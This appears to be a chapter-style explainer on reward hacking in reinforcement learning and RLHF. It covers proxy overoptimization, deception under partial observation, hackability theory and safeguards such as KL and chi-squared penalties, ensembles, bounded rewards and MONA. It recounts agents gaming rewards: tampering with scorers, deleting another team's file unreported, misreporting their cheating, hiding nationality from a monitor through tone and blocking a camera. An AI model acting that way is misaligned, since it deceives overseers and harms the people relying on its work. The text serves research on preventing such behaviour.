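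Gao and colleagues could reach higher gold scores with larger reward models and more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. That threshold applies to their language task, but simulated robots have learned well from a few hundred comparisons.

Policy size made little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable agents exploit a proxy more. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, while Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of at least 100, and their traffic proxy had a loophole that only larger networks found. It is unclear how far either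 result applies to today's much more capable models.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no formula for its effect. It adds that earlier researchers often took the reward model as given and didn't ask how much optimization a particular set of preferences can support. A designer with 500 answers would need to know this. Researchers have found the same rise and fall with methods that fit the policy directly to preferences, so leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

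### People who misjudge what they see

In the experiments above, a program usually supplied the right answers. People can also give wrong answers because they can't see enough. OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences*, about the project by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned instead to hold its hand in front of the object, so that it seemed to be grasping it from the camera's angle. The evaluators preferred these clips, and the reward model learned their preference correctly. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

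Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a person sees only part of what happens, forms a belief about the rest, and compares behaviors by their expected return under that belief.

Suppose part of the lobby is hidden behind a pillar. A careful crossing in full view is worth 6 points. A fast crossing behind the pillar is worth 9 if the parcel stays intact, but this robot always scrapes it, which makes the crossing worth only 2. The managers see the robot disappear and come out early. If they think there is an 80 percent chance that the parcel is intact, they value the crossing at

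0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6

Raters would prefer the careful crossing if they thought a scrape was more than 43 percent likely. But they will usually prefer the less careful one, so the robot will learn to scrape parcels where nobody can see.

For the general result, let G be a trajectory's true return and G_obs the return that people expect from what they see. Let E⁺ be the amount by which they overestimate it and E⁻ the amount by which they underestimate it, with zero for whichever doesn't apply. Then

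G_obs = G + E⁺ − E⁻

If the state fully determines what people see, ordinary preference learning with unlimited comparisons leads to the policy with the highest average G_obs. Suppose this policy looks better than the truly best policy (higher G_obs) but is worse (lower G). Then its E⁺ − E⁻ must also be higher, so it must make people overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation, as with the scraped parcels. The term applies when the agent's behavior produces a false belief, whether or not the agent intends it. They call the other outcome overjustification, where the agent gives up true return to avoid looking bad. For example, a robot might detour past the camera with every parcel to show that the parcel is intact. The same result applies to direct preference optimization.

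Modeling people's beliefs correctly may not be enough to determine the reward. In the pillar example, the managers' choices determine only the average value, 7.6. That fits 9 points for an intact parcel and 2 for a scraped one, but it also fits 7 and 10, which would make scraping the best behavior. Comparisons in which the managers can see a scrape could show which values are right, if a scrape counts the same wherever it happens. Lang and colleagues tested a method that knew a simulated person's beliefs exactly. It found the best policy in three of four small tests, while ordinary preference learning found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the choices had not determined the reward.

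Annotators can also give misleading feedback even when they can see everything. In the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, annotators tried to help the agent in Montezuma's Revenge by marking down clips in which it died. The game has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

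Today's agents do much more of their work where people don't see it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A person who checked only the free space would have approved the agent's work.

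Asking an agent what it did is an unreliable substitute for watching it. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models and asked them afterward about their cheating. The models said the cheating was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

### A wrong rule of combination

An objective can contain the right components in the wrong proportions. Pan and colleagues call this misweighting, and it affected four of their nine proxies. One of these four, which penalized lane changes too little, lowered the true reward, compared with four of the five proxies that measured the wrong quantity or measured it in too small an area. A missing or mistaken component may therefore be more dangerous than a wrong weight, though nine proxies is a small sample. In Riverraid, a reward that gave smooth movement too little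 weight did no harm as networks grew, but it eventually lowered the true reward with longer training.

Ibarz and colleagues had a similar problem with Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player rescues divers and has to resurface. They ran the game as one continuous episode and added a small penalty to the simulated teacher's reward whenever the player lost. The agent never learned to resurface, because the extra time shooting enemies was worth more than the penalty. The agent trained on comparisons scored about 500 points, while one trained on the game's own score reached 12,400.

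The comparisons also contributed, because they didn't show how much more valuable it was to bring the divers up than to shoot. A simulated teacher gives the same answer whether one clip beats another by 11 points to 10 or by 100 to 10, so a reward model can learn the size of the gap only from comparisons with clips that score in between. This makes it harder to learn how large the rewards should be relative to each other, even if every answer is correct.

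If OpenAI's account is right, the GPT-4o update was a larger case of the same error.

### Why safe proxies are rare

Ideally, a designer would use a proxy that training can never turn against the intended objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

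Here J₁ and J₂ are the policies' expected returns under the two rewards. Switching from π to π′ raises one return and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and increasing the proxy return can never reduce the true return.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally important. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

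A proxy that ranks every fixed behavior correctly can still fail once the agent can randomize. Suppose the lobby robot can take a route along the wall, take the slow route, or wait at the door.

| Behavior | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Wall route | 10 | 10 |
| Slow route | 5 | 9 |
| Waiting at the door | 0 | 0 |
| Wall route 60% of the time, waiting 40% | 6 | 6 |

The proxy and the true reward rank the three fixed behaviors in the same order. But switching from the slow route to the random mixture raises the proxy return from 5 to 6 and lowers the true return from 9 to 6. No such mixture would exist if the slow route's return were the same fraction of the way from the worst behavior's to the best behavior's under both rewards.

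This holds in general because a policy's expected return is a sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, weighted by the rewards. The visit counts that policies can produce fill a continuous region, so if two rewards point in even slightly different directions, some small change in behavior increases one return and decreases the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable over all policies only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy doesn't help, because they still fill a continuous region.

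Useful unhackable pairs always exist for a finite set of policies that don't all behave the same way. The guarantee that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove for repaired rewards relies on a set of only two policies, the trained policy and the reference policy.

A weighted sum of an environment reward and a preference reward is still a single reward, so the theorem applies to it too. Unless the sum ranks every policy exactly as the designer would, some change in behavior raises the total but makes the result worse by the designer's standards. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the definition of hackability is very strict. It counts tiny losses and policies that training would never reach, so a hackable reward may still work well in practice.

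### What a second signal can and can't prevent

The case for combining two signals is that each can penalize what the other misses, so a behavior that exploits one will often score badly on the other. The lobby program has no term for visitors' comfort, but the managers can see a close pass. The program also counts every second of a six-second delay that the managers may not notice.

If the two signals are simply added, a large enough gain on one can offset any loss on the other. The second signal also gives the agent more to exploit.

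Suppose that a delivery earns 50 points and each second subtracts one, but a faulty scanner at the desk records a delivery every time the parcel passes. The robot can deliver the parcel, reverse through the people waiting at the desk and pass the scanner again, earning 100 points for deliveries in 40 seconds. The reward model gives this behavior a score of −8. But the reward model is also faulty, and gives +9 to a robot that drives slow circles far from everyone before delivering the parcel after 60 seconds.

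| Behavior | Environment return | Preference score | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 3 | Total at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 30 | −2 | 28 | 24 | 20 |
| Slow route | 24 | 1 | 25 | 27 | **29** |
| Scanning the parcel twice | 60 | −8 | **52** | **36** | 20 |
| Circling before delivery | −10 | 9 | −1 | 17 | **35** |

At λ = 3, the slow route beats the fast one, as the preference reward was meant to ensure. But scanning the parcel twice beats both, because the 36 extra points of environment reward outweigh a penalty of 27. Raising λ to 5 stops the double scanning, but the robot circles instead. The slow route has the highest total only if λ is between 4 and 4.25. If the reward model gave circling 10 points instead of 9, no value of λ would give the slow route the highest total.

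The problem arises partly because the objective adds the two scores. If the managers instead required an environment return of at least 20 and a preference score of at least 0, only the slow route would qualify. But minimums also depend on accurate scores. If nobody had compared a clip of double scanning, the reward model might score it zero, and it would pass both tests.

How much a second signal helps therefore depends on whether the two fail in different cases. People and programs often do, so there is good reason to use both. But neither the managers nor the program would detect a parcel being scraped behind the pillar, so adding their scores together wouldn't discourage it. Two signals can also share a bias. If users like flattery and the reward model was trained on the preferences of people who also like it, adding a reward based on users' ratings encourages even more flattery.

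### How often current agents cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often each of 20 models cheats on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal's examples of cheating include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a forbidden boundary.

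OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent, and that the seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Some of the most capable models cheat very little, so greater ability doesn't have to mean more reward hacking. But Gray Swan tests finished models, whose developers may use different training data, instructions and safety training as well as different rewards. Its tracker therefore can't show whether adding a preference reward made any of these models cheat more or less.

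Rates also depend on the test. AISI's July 2026 study tested five older models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules, and all five cheated in some runs. 茄子 (2026) reports the rates in a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告*. They range from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. AISI used another language model to detect the cheating and describes its figures as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

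The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging, even if they cheat no more often.

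## Keeping optimization from exploiting the combined reward

At λ = 3, the lobby robot earned its highest total by scanning the same parcel twice. A designer who doesn't know the scanner is faulty can't correct the reward for it, but can still make training less likely to exploit such errors. The designer can keep the robot close to known behavior, give uncertain scores less weight, cap scores, or limit how far into the future rewards count.

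### Staying close to a reference policy

The most common safeguard subtracts a penalty from the combined reward that grows as the new policy departs from a reference policy. For language models, the penalty is usually a coefficient κ times the KL divergence between the two policies.

Suppose an older lobby robot takes the fast route in 50 percent of deliveries, takes the slow route in 49.8 percent, scans twice in 0.1 percent and circles in 0.1 percent. At λ = 3, the totals were 24 for the fast route, 27 for the slow route, 36 for scanning twice and 17 for circling. With κ = 1, the best policy under the penalty scans twice in 94 percent of deliveries. With κ = 10, it scans twice in 0.3 percent, but it also takes the fast route in 43 percent, even though the slow route has a higher total. A penalty strong enough to prevent the exploit also limits the improvement the managers wanted.

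*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For example, average speed correlates with short commutes when people drive normally, but not when cars park on the ramp. This definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues because it ignores small losses and counts a policy as reward hacking only if the designer would have done better to keep the reference policy.

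It also leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation, and measure each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the new and reference policies visit states and take actions. To calculate it, the new policy's frequency for each state-action pair is divided by the reference policy's. This ratio is averaged over the new policy's visits, and 1 is subtracted. If r is 0.8, χ² is 1.44 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation, the true reward rises by at least 0.35 standard deviations. If χ² is 4 instead, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

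### Why visits matter more than action probabilities

The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state, but small differences can add up. Suppose the older robot has a 0.1 percent chance each second of turning into a dead end behind the reception desk, where it gets stuck, and a new policy raises this to 1 percent. The action probabilities hardly differ, but the chance that the robot is stuck after five minutes rises from 26 to 95 percent. In the insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step produced glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

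Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a broad family of penalties on action probabilities can't guarantee an improvement in true reward. They prefer χ² divergence to KL divergence because χ² penalizes unusual behavior more heavily. If the new policy visits a state 1,000 times as often as the reference policy, χ² uses the ratio itself, 1,000, while KL uses its logarithm, about 6.9.

Calculating these ratios directly is infeasible in a large task, so the researchers train a second network to tell apart the states and actions the two policies visit. They use its output to estimate the ratio for each state and action, then subtract a corresponding penalty from the reward.

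They tested this on the four tasks later used for PBRR. The table shows the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), with traffic and insulin rewards in thousands.

| Task | No penalty | Reference policy | Best penalty on action probabilities | Best penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Lockdowns | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
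| Insulin | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both kinds of penalty prevented the worst results, but only penalties on state visits clearly improved on the reference policy in the lockdown and insulin tasks. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two kinds don't differ, because each sequence of words leads to a different state. In a chat test, the χ² penalty did slightly better than the KL penalty and was more reliable. One of the five KL runs won only 12 percent of comparisons with the starting model, while every χ² run won at least 52 percent.

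The researchers chose the best penalty weight for each method in the table using the true reward, which a designer doesn't have. In all four control tasks, the best weight for the χ² penalty on visits was about a fifth of the proxy's standard deviation, so a similar setting might work elsewhere. But in the traffic task, cutting that weight to a quarter brought back almost all of the reward hacking.

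The method also needs a decent reference policy. In the lockdown task, the best penalized policy still fell far short of one trained on the true reward. In the tomato task, the reference policy had learned from the true reward before the researchers added 10 percent random actions. Most designers don't have such a good starting point. PBRR can work with a poor reference policy, but a penalty pulls the new policy toward whatever the reference does, so if the older robot always brushes past visitors, the new one will tend to do the same.

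In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) add that distance from a reference policy doesn't measure danger, since a harmful new strategy can be closer to that policy than a harmless one. The strength of a penalty on this distance is also hard to set if nobody can detect the reward hacking it is meant to prevent.

### Ensembles that take a cautious score

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same behavior. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, so a cautious designer can lower the score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares the average score with two cautious alternatives: the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

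Suppose five reward models score the lobby's slow route and an unfamiliar route:

| Route | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.2, 1, 1, 1, 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Unfamiliar | 5, 4, 4, 3, −6 | 2 | −6 | −6.2 |

The unfamiliar route has the higher average score, but the slow route is higher on both cautious scores. With a cautious score, the robot might miss a good new route, but it is less likely to exploit an error that only some of the models make.

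Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. In some experiments, they reversed 25 percent of its answers to imitate disagreement among annotators. They trained five small reward models on the same answers, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final score over single models by up to about 30 percent with clean answers and 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy answers, the score eventually fell when they used the plain average, but not when they used either cautious score.

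Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious scores alone reduced the exploitation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it. With a single reward model, stopping it required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. The two safeguards therefore worked better together than either did alone.

The undetermined constant in each reward model's scores can make an ensemble's lowest score, used as a cautious estimate, meaningless. If one model's scores are all ten points lower than the others', the lowest score will always come from that model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* by penalizing the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which keeps every model's scores centered near zero.

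### Why the models can share an error

Reward models can agree and still be wrong. If every courteous crossing that the managers saw went past the window, five models trained on those clips may all learn to reward driving near it. Their scores will then agree, so neither cautious score will correct the error.

Reward models for text can also share errors from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns from general text. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and chat. Reward models with the same pretraining were more likely to overrate each other's choices.

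Ensembles with varied pretraining worked better than those with shared pretraining, and both beat single reward models, but neither eliminated reward hacking. Summaries became too short when training rewarded factual accuracy and too long when it rewarded overall quality, and chat models overused formulaic answers. *Helping or Herding?* attributes these failures to errors that all members of the ensemble shared. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble with a systematic bias still converges, but to the policy that is best under the biased reward.

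Ensembles also take more memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. In a combined objective, an ensemble of preference models checks only the preference reward, so it can't detect errors in the environment reward, such as the lobby's scanner counting the same parcel twice.

### Bounded scores

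Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave the reward model unchanged but limit how much any response can earn. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each response's score with that of a response from the reference policy:

bounded reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − reference score)))

This is the Bradley–Terry probability that people would prefer the new response. It rises quickly at first and then levels off below 1. The agent therefore has a strong reason to improve on the reference response but gains little by raising an already high score.

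Bounding can make a weighted sum much less sensitive to the choice of λ. The lobby's preference scores were −2 for the fast route, 1 for the slow route, −8 for scanning twice and 9 for circling. If the fast route is the reference, the bounded rewards are 0.5, 0.95, 0.002 and 0.99998. Circling now has almost no advantage over the slow route. The slow route has the highest total for any λ between about 38 and 717, whereas with the original scores λ had to be between 4 and 4.25.

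The environment reward also needs a limit. Each extra scan adds 50 points and takes 20 seconds, so it gains a net 30 points. If the robot could scan a parcel 24 times in one trip, no λ would give the slow route the highest total. Bounding also hides differences among very bad outcomes. A crossing that scores eight points below the reference gets 0.0003, and one that scores 20 points below gets almost zero, so the bounded reward barely favors the less harmful crossing.

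Fu and colleagues compared PAR with seven other methods on a 2-billion-parameter chat model. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3 preferred each trained model to the starting model, after an adjustment for length.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0% |
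| Average the weights of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Rescale between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Ordinary normalization did nothing to prevent the collapse. Clipping also limits the reward but failed completely, so a limit alone isn't enough.

PAR mainly kept the model good for longer during training, so the choice of when to stop matters less. It did little to improve the model's peak performance. It also helped less on Qwen3-4B-Base, which didn't collapse without it, and with GRPO, the algorithm used for DeepSeek-R1. All the tests used dialogue data, so they don't show whether PAR helps when a program also checks answers for correctness.

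### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Some exploits take several steps. An agent might first disable a sensor, which earns nothing, and then collect rewards that the sensor would have prevented. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the first step because of the rewards that follow. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, to break this connection. It works as follows:

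1. The agent takes an action.
2. The environment gives its immediate reward.
3. An overseer judges how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next.
4. Training reinforces the action according to the sum of the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Later rewards have no effect on it.

The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer. TAMER used approval in the same short-sighted way. If the approval exactly matched the best achievable future return, MONA would find the best policy.

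Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards in the two language-model tests.

In a programming experiment, a model wrote test cases and then code that had to pass them. An AI judge scored the test cases for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The ordinary agent learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked for code to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent received less reward in training but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

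In the second setting, a model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The setting was designed so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but an AI monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent learned to convey it through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never penalized this. The MONA agent earned a reward of about 0.4, the most possible without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality didn't affect its performance.

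The third setting was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in just one.

### What MONA costs and where it fails

MONA reduced training reward in these tests, but mostly reward that the designers didn't want the agent to earn. The more serious drawback is that an agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and experts first took for a mistake. None of the three settings contained such a strategy, so the tests don't measure how much performance MONA would lose in a task that does.

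The grid test showed a related trade-off. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent sometimes failed to finish the task unless it was trained to look several steps ahead. Training it to look further ahead improved performance, but beyond some point the agent began blocking the camera again.

MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that need only one step, such as flattering a user or writing code that returns the expected answers to known tests. And the approval must not depend on actual outcomes. In one version of the loan test, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to influence that copy through tone, and the discrimination returned.

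In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future agents whose plans people can't reliably check. They considered it unnecessary for the models of the time and recommended better monitoring for those.

### Checking the result outside training

None of these experiments added a task reward to a reward model trained on people's comparisons. Coste, Eisenstein, Fu and their colleagues optimized learned rewards alone, and Laidlaw and colleagues optimized either a written reward or a learned one. MONA did add approval to environment rewards, but the approval came from programs and AI judges, not people. So a designer who combines the two kinds of reward can't assume a safeguard will work as well as it did in these tests, and has to check the trained policy.

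The most direct check is to ask people for new comparisons of the trained policy and the reference policy. Suppose the managers prefer the new lobby robot in 30 of 50 pairs of deliveries. That is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval is about 46 to 74 percent, so the new robot may be no better. With 120 wins in 200 pairs, the interval narrows to between 53 and 67 percent.

The same answers can test the reward model. If it predicted 80 percent of the managers' choices on old clips but predicts only 55 percent on new ones, the robot is probably now behaving in ways that the model can't score reliably. Fu and colleagues found that their reward model's predicted win rate closely matched the AI judge's until reward hacking began, so a growing gap between the two could be a warning.

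An evaluation should also be independent enough of the training signal to catch its errors. Eisenstein and colleagues discuss an experiment by Yuntao Bai and others (2022) in which one reward model trained the policy and another, fitted to separate comparisons, measured the result. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. But both models had the same pretraining, so the divergence may have understated how much the policy exploited the first model. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used a judge that was not trained on the reward models' data.

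AI judges need checking too. Two PAR researchers compared 200 pairs of responses and preferred the trained model's in 70.0 and 71.5 percent of them, close to the AI judge's 68.5 percent. On individual pairs, each agreed with the judge only about 75 percent of the time and with the other researcher 78 percent of the time.

Designers have to keep some evaluation signals out of the reward. By occasionally inspecting parcels for scrapes, the building managers can learn things they can't learn from the program or the camera. If they instead add the camera's damage reports to the reward, the robot may learn to keep damaged parcels out of view, much as the loan agent learned to avoid its monitor. Choosing the best of many trained robots by an evaluation score also optimizes for that score, though less strongly than training does, so the designer needs a final set of inspections that played no part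 in choosing the robot.

The last check is to freeze the combined reward, including λ, and train a new policy on it from scratch. By retraining Atari agents, Ibarz and colleagues found that a reward can fail this test even when the first policy trained on it did well. If a new lobby robot starts scanning parcels twice, the managers should repair the reward before using it in another building, even if the first robot still behaves well.
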